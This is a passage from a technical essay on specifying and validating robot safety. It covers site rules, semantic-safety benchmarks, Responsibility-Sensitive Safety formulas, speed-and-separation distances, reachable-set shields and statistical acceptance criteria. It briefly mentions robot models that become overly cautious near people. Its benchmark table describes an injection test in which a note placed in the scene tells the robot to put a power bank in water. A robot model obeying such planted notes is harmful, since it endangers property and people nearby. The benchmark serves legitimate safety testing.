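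A workplace can have something close to its own traffic code. In the United States, the federal rule for powered industrial trucks requires drivers to observe site speed limits, keep about three truck lengths from the truck ahead, and slow down and sound the horn at cross aisles where their view is blocked. A developer of autonomous mobile robots can turn most of these duties into requirements. But the duties cover only driving, not tasks such as a robot arm passing a tool to a worker.

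Site rules can also answer questions that a general test of the robot's AI leaves open. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that good behaviour in tests does not establish what a specific robot is allowed to do at a specific site.

The parents could adopt a site rule that the robot carries no knives while a child is in the kitchen. This would settle the example but make the robot somewhat less convenient, and it would leave open whether scissors count as knives and whether a child in the doorway is in the kitchen. A visiting grandparent may not know the rule, and a three-year-old cannot be expected to follow one. A warehouse worker who knows that robots turn left at the end of an aisle can help avoid a collision, but the kitchen robot has to allow for the child doing anything.

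### Instructions and manuals

The parent's request specifies what kind of object the robot should fetch and who should receive it. The parent does not mention the child, probably because they can see the child and think the need for care is obvious. They also do not say what the robot should do if the child makes the same request.

A sensible robot would ask or decline when an instruction leaves too much unspecified. PurSec Lab's *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* tests this with harmless requests that are ambiguous, contradictory, physically impossible or based on a false premise. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview abstained in 93.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 Mini in 88.6%. Even the better model did not abstain in about one case in 16. A high abstention rate is not enough by itself, because a robot that declined every request would score 100%.

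The manufacturer has to plan for foreseeable misuse and cannot rely on a warning alone. It could state in the manual that the robot must not carry sharp objects near children, but a parent with both hands in a bowl of dough might ask for a knife anyway. The statement defines the robot's intended use and may affect who pays after an accident, but the manufacturer still has to determine how the robot should respond to such a request.

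### Conventions for passing and handing over

People have habits for these situations. An adult handing over a knife usually offers the handle or puts the knife down for the other person to pick up. A robot with one two-finger gripper can't easily offer the handle while holding it, and a thin, smooth blade may slip if the robot grips that instead. Putting the knife on the worktop is probably the better convention for this robot.

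The convention specifies how the robot should hand the knife to the parent, but it assumes that the recipient watches the blade and waits. It does not cover what the robot should do if the child reaches up to the worktop first. A policy trained on demonstrations between adults may learn the convention without learning that it depends on the recipient watching and waiting.

Conventions for passing in a corridor also vary between places and are sometimes unsafe. Automated cars face the same problem on the road. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts recommended that cars adapt how they yield to local norms but uphold legal standards where local habits are unsafe. Developers of home robots have no legal standard for handovers to apply when a household's habits are unsafe.

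### Written rules for semantic safety

Semantic safety concerns harm that depends on what objects are and how they affect each other. A robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still drop a phone into water. Several groups have tried to write rules for such cases and to test whether AI models follow them.

The best-known tests are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, whose scenarios came partly from real injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), published at the same time, defines alignment as the share of yes-or-no safety judgements that match those of human assessors. The first paper also tested "constitutions", which are rules of safe behaviour in ordinary language that developers place at the start of a model's prompt. Automatically amending one generated constitution raised its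 alignment rate from 68.7% to 80.6%. In effect, the assessors' answers serve as the missing specification, but only for the scenes they judged.

ASIMOV-2.0 followed in 2025 with tests of injury risk, limits specific to a robot's body, and dangers that develop in a video. *ARC* reports that no major model of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, kept its rate of constraint violations below 30%. Newer models have since replaced these. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores.

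Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, published detailed results in November. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm, in five categories:

| Category | Example | What counts as a safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-level refusal | Put a phone into water | Refusing or stopping in time |
| Plan repair | Move a cup past a laptop | Finishing the task by a safe plan |
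| Execution-time hazard | A cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell | Stopping in time |
| Injection | A note in the scene tells the robot to put a power bank in water | Ignoring the note and finishing the real task |
| Sequential memory | A person asks to be handed a pan that was heated earlier | Stopping the harmful step and finishing the safe ones |

The harm rate is the share of runs that cause harm or create potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Across six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, it ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The highest figure equals ten runs in 13, so it probably comes from the physical arm.

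Zhu and colleagues then added a written safety policy, which users can adapt to their own surroundings. The policy goes to the model that plans the robot's actions and to a second model that checks the instruction, each proposed action, and critical steps such as opening the gripper. The harm rate fell for all six planning models, and four caused no harm on the physical arm. This is encouraging, but 13 tasks is a small sample. If each task ran once, a robot with a true harm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 13 without harm.

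RoboRisk cannot settle what the robot should do with the kitchen knife. The test's designers have to decide what good behaviour is before they can score anything, and the right answer depends on how they classify the scene. If they classified it as a task-level refusal, only declining or stopping would be correct. If they classified it as a plan repair, the robot would have to deliver the knife by a safe route, and a refusal would count as incomplete. If the child ran in halfway through, stopping would be correct.

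Too much caution is also a problem. Zhu and colleagues found that some models became overly cautious when people were near the physical robot, although they carried on smoothly in similar simulated scenes. If a written policy listed only dangers, the robot's makers would have no grounds for calling this a defect.

### How clear is traffic law?

This comparison may make driving look better specified than it is. The Department for Transport found no clear definition of careful and competent driving in the responses to its call for evidence, and people in its workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. Existing mathematical models of a careful and competent driver cover interactions among only one to three road users, according to *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At a crowded junction, two driving examiners might disagree as much as the two engineers in the kitchen.

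But traffic law is vague mainly in borderline cases. It settles which side of the road to use and what a red light means, and courts can resolve many of the remaining disputes. The kitchen has a few clear rules, such as never pointing the blade at the child, but no institution decides the remaining cases and informs every manufacturer of its decisions.

Rules can be easier to set and enforce in a closed workplace than on a public road. The employer can write them, mark them on the floor, train everybody who enters and discipline those who ignore them. If two robots keep blocking each other at a corner, the site manager can make the aisle one-way the next day. Such rules still fail when visitors don't know them or when staff take short cuts under time pressure. Even so, the second premise of the argument is weakest for an AMR in a well-run warehouse and strongest for an arm in a home.

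The home robot's maker can still write a specification from these sources. For example, the robot might bring the knife only at an adult's request, keep the blade low and away from the child, stop before the child can reach it, and leave it at the back of the worktop. If the robot lost sight of the child, it would put the knife down at the nearest place out of reach and say so. Engineers could test every part of this specification. But another maker could reasonably decide that its robot should refuse to bring the knife at all, and would then count even a delivery that met all these conditions as a failure. Until the makers agree on a specification, nobody can compare the two robots by their failure counts.

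## Formal models of safe motion

Makers can agree more easily on how fast a robot may move towards a person than on whether it should fetch a knife, because safe motion depends mainly on distance, speed and brakes. Car engineers and robot engineers have each written formulas for the distance needed to stop in time, assuming the worst that somebody else could reasonably do. A controller that leaves less than this distance has behaved wrongly even if nobody was hurt, so testers can count near misses without arguing about each one.

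### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known model for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced it. RSS concerns "nominal safety", which the paper defines as the safety of driving decisions while hardware and software work without error, so it covers much the same kind of risk as SOTIF.

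No car can rule out every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the cars beside it steer into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is not to drive. The goal of RSS is therefore a car that never causes an accident and that compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS interprets the legal duty of care through five informal rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

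The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe distance *d* between a car and the one ahead:

*d = max(0, v(r)·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v(r) + a·ρ)² / 2b(r) − v(f)² / 2b(f))*

- ***v(r)*** and ***v(f)*** are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ***ρ*** is the rear car's response time.
- ***a*** is the hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time.
- ***b(r)*** is the braking that the rear car will achieve, at the least, after it has responded.
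- ***b(f)*** is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap required. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for *ρ* and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b(r)* and *b(f)*. With these values, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the rear car must stay about 34 metres behind. It would need 59 metres if the front car could stop instantly.

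When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may do anything during the response time except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake at *b(r)* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the distance is unsafe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the car ahead. The distance is safe when the car sets off. If it later becomes unsafe, the proper response either restores a safe distance or stops the car before contact, and the car may set off again only once the distance is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for the forward direction with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

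The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than *b(f)* and never reverses. The rear car must also know the relevant distance and speeds, respond within *ρ* and achieve *b(r)* on the actual road surface. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the model to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. They conclude that no collisions can occur if all road users follow its rules, an outcome they call "utopia".

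Real road users sometimes break the rules, and RSS then assigns responsibility. Hasuo compares its principles to contracts, which each party must keep and may assume the others will keep too. The party that broke them is liable for the accident. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that this way of assigning responsibility can give problematic results when a vehicle helps somebody by departing from the proper response.

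### What IEEE 2846 took from RSS

IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, builds on the same idea but does not prescribe the formula. RSS was among the research behind the standard, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. The binding part is a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users might foreseeably behave, according to the working group's overview (IEEE, 2022). "Reasonably foreseeable" means "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

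When one car follows another, developers have to assume a limit on how hard the front car brakes, which corresponds to *b(f)* in RSS. The sample assumptions for pedestrians crossing the road limit their speed, how quickly they change direction and how long they take to respond. The overview gives these limits as symbols without values. The non-binding part of the standard lists features that safety models have in common, including a definition of "proper responses".

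The scope on IEEE's working group page, *WG*, covers only road vehicles and excludes errors of perception and prediction. The page also lists IEEE 3321-2024, which offers guidance on finding values for the limits. A robot maker could copy this method quite easily by listing everyone the robot may meet and writing down a limit for each kind of movement. The list would fit well beside the ODD, because a person who exceeds a limit is a triggering condition the maker has already named.

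### Speed and separation near people

Robot engineers already have such a formula. In speed and separation monitoring, one of the collaborative modes in ISO/TS 15066, the robot slows down or stops so that it never reaches a person while it is moving. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes the calculation in a binding annex, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. As quoted in *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the protective separation distance has six parts:

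*S = S(h) + S(r) + S(s) + C + Z(d) + Z(r)*

- ***S(h)*** is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- ***S(r)*** is the distance the robot covers while it reacts.
- ***S(s)*** is the robot's stopping distance.
- ***C*** is how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- ***Z(d)*** and ***Z(r)*** allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

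The intrusion allowance *C* can be large. For a light curtain, Ding and colleagues give the ISO 13855 formula *C* = 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For *d* = 30, the allowance is about 13 centimetres.

If the robot brakes at a constant rate *b*, the calculation becomes simpler. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives this version, in which *C* covers the uncertainty of perception:

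*S = v(h)·(T + v/b) + v·T + v²/2b + C*

Here *v(h)* is the person's speed towards the robot, *v* is the robot's speed towards the person and *T* is the robot's reaction time. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual default, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Without allowances, the distances are:

| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel while reacting | Robot's braking distance | Total |
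|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 1.76 m | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 2.96 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 1.31 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.05 m | 0.06 m | 0.67 m |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of every total. Better brakes therefore help twice, because they shorten the robot's path and also leave the person less time to walk into it. Amazon's AMR may still drive at 2.0 metres per second when somebody is just over two metres away, so with the same reaction time it would have to brake at about 3.2 metres per second squared. (In Amazon's documents, "RSS" stands for Runtime Safety Supervisor and has nothing to do with Mobileye's model.)

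Engineers can also solve the formula for the highest safe speed at a given distance:

*v(max) = √(v(h)² + (b·T)² + 2b·(S − C)) − b·T − v(h)*

This version is useful at blind corners. If shelving hides people until they are one metre from the robot, the robot in the example may approach the corner at no more than 0.77 metres per second.

### A person without duties

Both formulas add the distance covered while reacting to the distance covered while braking, which lets a computer check now whether there will be enough room to stop. RSS then subtracts the front car's braking distance, because that car keeps moving forward as it brakes. The robot formula instead adds the distance the person moves, assuming that the person will not slow down.

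RSS doesn't always allow smaller gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate their treatment of pedestrians with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a rate of 2 metres per second squared for both acceleration and braking. The following table applies these values to a person in front of the example robot at 1.0 metre per second, assuming the robot doesn't accelerate while it reacts.

| Person | RSS | Speed and separation |
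|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.85 m | 1.31 m |
| Walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 3.09 m | 1.31 m |

RSS requires less room for the standing person because it assumes that they would start gradually and then stop again. It requires more for the walking person because it reserves their full stopping distance, so that no contact occurs. The robot formula guarantees only that the robot has stopped by the time the person arrives. A person who keeps walking will bump into the stationary robot, which is usually acceptable with an AMR on a level floor.

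The more important difference appears when the person doesn't respond as expected. Under RSS, a car with a green light may pass a pedestrian on the pavement at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible. In another example, a pedestrian runs along a residential street and a car enters their path far enough ahead. If the runner fails to stop and hits the car, the runner is responsible. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the required distance at about 15 metres, although their stated values seem to give only about 5.)

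Robot makers can adopt the practice of stating assumptions from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), but they can't adopt its assumption that other people will behave responsibly. A worker who steps backwards into an aisle while reading a label has usually broken no rule, and a toddler has no duty to avoid a robot. Even where a site rule gives robots priority, a manufacturer cannot treat an injury as acceptable because the worker forgot the rule.

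The robot formula still depends on assumptions about people, and these can be wrong. IEEE's overview lists a maximum speed of 4.0 metres per second for jogging, and higher maximums for jaywalkers. If somebody jogs towards the example robot at that speed, the distance the robot needs at full speed rises from 2.96 to 5.6 metres. A wet floor that halves the braking rate raises this distance to 5.56 metres even if the person walks. The brakes work as designed in both cases, so ISO 21448 would treat the jogger and the wet floor as triggering conditions.

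The simplified formula assumes that the robot holds its speed while it reacts, but a learned controller might command an acceleration then. If the robot speeds up at 1 metre per second squared from 1.0 metre per second, it needs about 14 centimetres more distance. RSS includes a term for this that robot engineers would do well to adopt.

### RSS on mobile robots

Direct applications of RSS to mobile robots are hard to find in the research literature. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*. They used data to learn how road users share responsibility for avoiding collisions, and built these shares into a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a controller's commands within safe limits. They wanted to avoid the excessive caution that comes from always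 assuming the worst. They tested the method on real driving data, so the work provides no evidence about warehouse robots.

Learned shares would also be risky in a warehouse. If the data showed that workers step aside nine times out of ten, a robot that learned to rely on this would be dangerous the tenth time. A robot can use people's usual behavior to plan a smooth route, but people are not obliged to do something just because they usually do it.

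RSS suits encounters between robots much better, because a single operator can make every robot in a fleet follow the same rule, which nobody can do with drivers on a public road. Suppose one AMR follows another at 2.0 metres per second. The following robot responds within 0.1 seconds, accelerates at no more than 1 metre per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 2 or more. If the robot ahead never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared, the formula gives a minimum gap of 0.64 metres. If the robot ahead might stop instantly, the minimum rises to 1.31 metres. The smaller gap saves space on a crowded floor, but it is too short if the robot ahead runs into a rack.

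Warehouses often have open areas without lanes, and RSS has a version for such areas, which include car parks. This version works out every path that each vehicle could take, either braking or carrying on, and checks whether any of these paths meet. It assumes that vehicles move in roughly circular arcs. Many AMRs can turn on the spot, so their makers would have to define the possible paths differently.

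### Reachable sets for robot arms

An arm has neither a lane nor a single direction of travel, and each of its links moves differently. Engineers can still bound its reachable set, which contains every state the arm could get into within a given time. They do the same for the person. A hand that can move at up to 1.6 metres per second can reach any point within 32 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so programs use simpler shapes that are certain to contain them.

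Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed this approach into a "shield" that supervises any controller, including a learned one. In the version by Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the shield repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It measures where the person and the robot are.
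2. It plans one short step of the movement that the controller wants, followed by a complete stop. The planned stop is the fail-safe trajectory.
3. It calculates the space that the person's body parts and the robot's links could occupy until the stop is complete.
4. If these spaces never overlap at the same time, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last fail-safe trajectory that passed the check.

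The safety proof is again an induction. The robot starts from a standstill and takes a step only if a verified stop can follow it, so it always has a safe way to stop. The proof holds regardless of what the controller proposes, which is an advantage for learned policies because engineers can retrain them without redoing the proof.

The proof requires known limits on the error and delay in measuring the person's pose, and on how fast the person can move. The researchers mention 1.6 metres per second as a possible limit for every body part, but ISO 13855 uses 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand. If the shield used the lower figure, the guarantee could fail to cover a quick grab.

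Thumm and colleagues also allow contact if the robot's energy is low enough. The shield calculates whether the robot could clamp the person, for instance against a table, or the person would be free to move away. Experiments the researchers cite found that safe contact forces can be up to 20 times higher when the person is free. Distinguishing the two cases can let the arm move faster most of the time.

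### Filtering a learned policy

Römer and colleagues applied this method to diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short series of movements. Their filter keeps the arm on its intended path and changes only its speed. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble those in the demonstrations when the arm slows down. Many other filters steer the robot away from a person. This can bring the arm into positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the policy may behave unpredictably.

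The team tested the filter on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into a mouth. The energy limit for the hand was 0.265 joules, or 0.014 joules if the arm could clamp it. The limit for the fork was lower, at 0.001 joules, because the fork might touch an eye. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, also attempted the handover. Each result comes from 30 runs.

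| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with filter | Share of time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Every run without the filter violated the limits at some point, while no run with it did. A violation means that the arm had too much energy where contact was possible, whether or not it hit anything. The differences in success were one run in 30, which could easily be chance, and do not suggest that the filter made the policies much worse.

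The robot completed 43% of the sorting runs with a filter based on a control barrier function and 80% with the path-consistent filter. The gap was wider in simulation, where a ball moved across the table. Average success over three tasks was 4% with the control barrier function and 69% or 72% with the path-consistent filter, depending on whether it allowed gentle contact. The path-consistent system achieved 70% with its safety interventions switched off, but a conventional controller without any filter reached 91%. The way the system converts the policy's commands into joint movements therefore lowered success by 21 percentage points even without interventions.

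These results are among the strongest evidence that a learned policy can work close to people under a limit that does not depend on the policy. They come from one robot arm in a laboratory, and the feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The team also fed a real person but reported no success rate for that test. In a product, the filter would be a safety function, so its sensors, software and computer would need a performance level.

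### Contact, held objects and clutter

Separation formulas require the robot to stop before contact, so they cannot be used when the task is to touch somebody. Engineers then have to limit the energy of the impact, and the limits can be very strict. If 4 kilograms of a moving arm take part in the impact, the limits in the handover task allow about 0.36 metres per second when the hand is free and 0.08 when the arm could clamp it. The limit for the eye allows about 0.02 metres per second.

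The published limits are also uncertain. ISO 10218-2 treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe in its reduced-speed mode, but Thumm and colleagues argue that heavy robots can exceed the force thresholds even at that speed. They also cite a laboratory study in which ISO's limits for clamped contact were too high to prevent skin damage from edged objects. Their shield limits the first impact, and a further mechanism has to release a person the robot has trapped.

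A held object changes the robot's shape. If the arm picks up a knife with a 20-centimetre blade, the reachable set must grow by the length of the blade, and the energy limit for a blunt gripper no longer applies. Designers can enter the dimensions of a known tool in advance, but an arm that picks unfamiliar objects from a table has to estimate their size and sharpness. The calculation also covers only the arm and what it is holding, so a dropped pan or spilled coffee can injure somebody while the arm stays within every limit.

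Clutter makes path-consistent braking less useful. If a bottle stands in its path, an arm that can only slow down will either hit the bottle or wait in front of it indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. Shelves and table edges also add places where the arm could clamp a hand, so the stricter energy limit applies more often and the robot slows down. A maker could add a planner that chooses a new path, but the policy would then start from a position that may be missing from its training data.

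### Stopping while balanced

Every method described so far ends with the robot at rest, and the proofs assume that a robot at rest is safe. A humanoid, however, has to keep balancing after it stops. Ding and colleagues measured how this affects the separation needed between robot and person, using a Unitree G1 that carried small cubes between two workstations. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a stable stand, and the whole response, including the light curtain, safety controller and wireless link, took up to about 1.1 seconds. At 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.76 metres in that time, and the separation must also include the robot's own travel and the intrusion allowance.

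This estimate may be too low because it seems to assume that the wireless message takes at most 39 milliseconds, while the configured time limit allows up to 192. With the longer delay, the response takes about 1.27 seconds and the person covers 2.04 metres. The team also interrupted the wireless connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot stopped without falling in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These 12 trials support the longer response time, but they are too few to establish a worst case.

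In RSS, braking harder is always at least as safe for the rear car. A walking robot, however, can lose its balance if it stops too abruptly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first. Its braking rate therefore depends on the phase of the step, and engineers have to use the lowest rate. Even then, the stopping distance depends on a balancing controller that nobody has certified. The RSS formula also has no term for a fall, although a toppling robot can land well beyond the point where its feet stopped.

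### When perception misses the person

The *Z* terms in the separation formula allow for errors in measured position, such as a person being 10 centimetres closer than the sensor indicates. No allowance of this kind covers a person the software fails to detect, such as a crouching worker it has labelled a carton. The program would then calculate the correct separation for a stationary carton, which is 0.35 metres when the robot moves at 1.0 metre per second, instead of the 1.31 metres needed for a person.

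The proofs for arms have the same weakness. Thumm and colleagues measured the person's pose with a motion-tracking system and suggest laser scanners or depth cameras as alternatives, but these preserve the guarantee only if their errors stay within known limits. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses deep learning to locate people and raises the robot's speed when everybody is far enough away. If such a system overlooks someone, it may speed up the robot while that person is close to it.

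Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object, but a stack of boxes can block the view of both.

A more robust method is to assume that every object a safety-rated scanner detects could move at the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, whether or not it looks like a person. The example robot would then have to slow to 0.77 metres per second whenever it came within a metre of a stack of cartons in its path. To let it pass the cartons faster, its makers would have to show how often its classifier mistakes a person for a carton, and that rate cannot be calculated from a braking formula.

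## Acceptance criteria without a human-driver baseline

Even if the makers of the warehouse robot measured how often its classifier mistakes a person for a carton, they would still have to decide what rate is low enough. Carmakers can compare their vehicles with human drivers, whose crashes and mileage public authorities already record. Robot makers have no comparable record for most of the tasks their machines take over, so they need another standard.

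### From tolerable harm to a test target

ISO 21448 separates the decision about risk from the evidence for it. As Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, quote the definitions, an acceptance criterion is a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", and a validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". A third quantity, the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, connects the two. With invented numbers, the warehouse robot might have:

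- **Acceptance criterion:** at most one serious injury in 10 million robot-hours.
- **Tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour:** at most one failure in 10,000 hours to slow down for a person within braking distance.
- **Validation target:** 30,000 hours of representative driving without any such failure.

The tolerable rate can be much higher than the injury rate because most failures hurt nobody. An example in an annex to ISO 21448 makes the conversion with three probabilities. If *A* is the accepted rate of harm and *R* the tolerable rate of the behaviour, then:

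*R = A / (P(exposed) · P(not avoided) · P(severe))*

Suppose the person is in the robot's path in one failure out of five, doesn't get out of the way in one of ten such cases, and is seriously injured in one collision out of 20. The product is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, so an *A* of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows an *R* of 10⁻⁴ per hour.

Putze and colleagues find three flaws in the standard's version of this calculation. The formula's probabilities need more conditions, since the severity of an impact depends on the behaviour that led to it. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour. If the robot can cause the same injury by setting off too early or by dropping a shelf, all three behaviours have to share the limit of 10⁻⁷. Finally, the example takes the three probabilities from field data as if they did not depend on the system. A faster robot causes worse injuries, and staff who have come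 to trust a robot may stop watching it, so figures from an older model could be too favourable.

Putze and colleagues point out that the standard's binding clauses allow a purely qualitative evaluation of every risk, although its examples of acceptance criteria are heavily quantitative. A team can also divide the overall criterion into a validation target for each class of scenario, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe. For example, the robot might have one target for picking aisles and another for loading docks.

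### The zero-event formula

The 30,000 hours come from a short piece of statistics. If a hazardous behaviour occurs at a constant average rate *R*, the chance of seeing none in *τ* hours is *e^(−Rτ)*. The tester chooses *τ* so that this chance is only 5% for a robot exactly at the limit:

*e^(−Rτ) = 0.05, so τ = −ln(0.05) / R ≈ 3 / R*

A robot worse than the limit therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

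The formula relies on the assumptions of the Poisson distribution. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) lists them: events do not coincide, their expected number grows in proportion to the amount of testing, and one event does not make another more likely. The test must also cover the situations that the system will meet in service. Robots can easily violate these assumptions. Retraining changes the event rate, and a new stack of pallets at a busy corner could cause five misses in one afternoon. Thirty thousand hours of testing on night shifts would provide little evidence of how safely a robot operates in a crowded aisle at noon.

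The robot fails the test if a single hazardous event occurs. The team cannot then extend the test, because repeated extensions would give a bad robot extra chances to pass. It can allow for events in advance, but the test must then be longer, at about 4.7/*R* hours if the plan permits one event and 6.3/*R* hours if it permits two.

A robot that meets the criterion can still fail the test. One with half the tolerated event rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3/*R* hours without an event, and one with a tenth of the rate has a 74% chance. A maker who wants to pass reliably therefore needs either a robot far better than the criterion or a longer test that permits a few events.

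### What human drivers provide

For cars, the acceptance criterion often comes from crash statistics. In ISO 21448's example of an automatic emergency brake, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Engineers calculate the average distance between these collisions by dividing the total distance vehicles travel in a year by the number of collisions, and may add a safety factor. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as positive risk balance, the principle that a system should prevent more harm than it causes. The comparison is strict in that most needless braking does not cause a collision, but lenient in that an emergency brake cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

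The largest published comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo, which operates robotaxis in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The benchmark is the crash rate of all human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways and adjusted for the districts where the robotaxis drive most.

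| Outcome | Robotaxis, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of robotaxi crashes. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the human benchmark predicts. None of the intervals accounts for possible errors in the benchmark, such as in its assumption that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes.

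*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, supports the direction of these results. The researchers read the official reports of driverless crashes up to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

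The study found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence about the fatal crash rate. By the zero-event formula, 50 million miles without a fatal crash shows only that the rate is probably below 0.06 per million miles. The human rate in the study was about 0.02 per million miles, so a fleet with twice that rate could plausibly have had no fatal crashes.

Comparisons like these need careful definitions. Operators had to report even very minor contacts, and Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the driverless incidents too slight for a police report. Many robotaxis also carry nobody, so fewer people are there to be injured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the share of crashes that caused an injury, which was 28% for driverless cars and 66% for human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Robot makers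 will face the same problem, because when an arm takes over a person's job, there is one fewer person nearby who could be injured.

### Why the driving figures do not transfer

No site manager would accept a robot maker's use of the human driver's injury rate as a limit. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate would allow a warehouse with 100 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, about 45 injury accidents a year. People tolerate dangerous roads partly because they want to travel on them, but a picker gets little benefit from a robot that delivers shelves to a colleague.

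The method might transfer to robots even if the number does not. It requires accident counts and exposure (miles or hours) for both the machine and the people it replaces. Robot makers can log their own accidents and hours, but the human figures are harder to get, and every candidate source for them has gaps.

### Workers who do the same task

The most direct comparison is with the people who did the job before the robot. According to US labour statistics, the private sector had about 2.4 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2023. At 200,000 hours a year for 100 full-time workers, this is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The figures include hours worked, but they cover whole industries, so they don't give separate rates for picking, driving and cleaning.

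Injury figures for human pickers also mostly count injuries that pickers suffer from doing the task themselves, such as back strain, and these disappear when a robot takes over. The people still at risk are colleagues and visitors, whom human pickers seldom injure. If the criterion were "no more injuries than before", the robot could injure bystanders as often as pickers used to injure themselves. Total harm would not rise, but people who gain nothing from the change would suffer all of it. A fairer baseline would count only injuries to others, and it would probably be very strict.

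### Manual forklifts

A forklift driver is the closest warehouse equivalent to a human motorist. Forklifts share aisles with people on foot, and an AMR that carries pallets may directly replace a forklift. Forklift accidents have killed roughly 70 workers a year in the United States in recent years.

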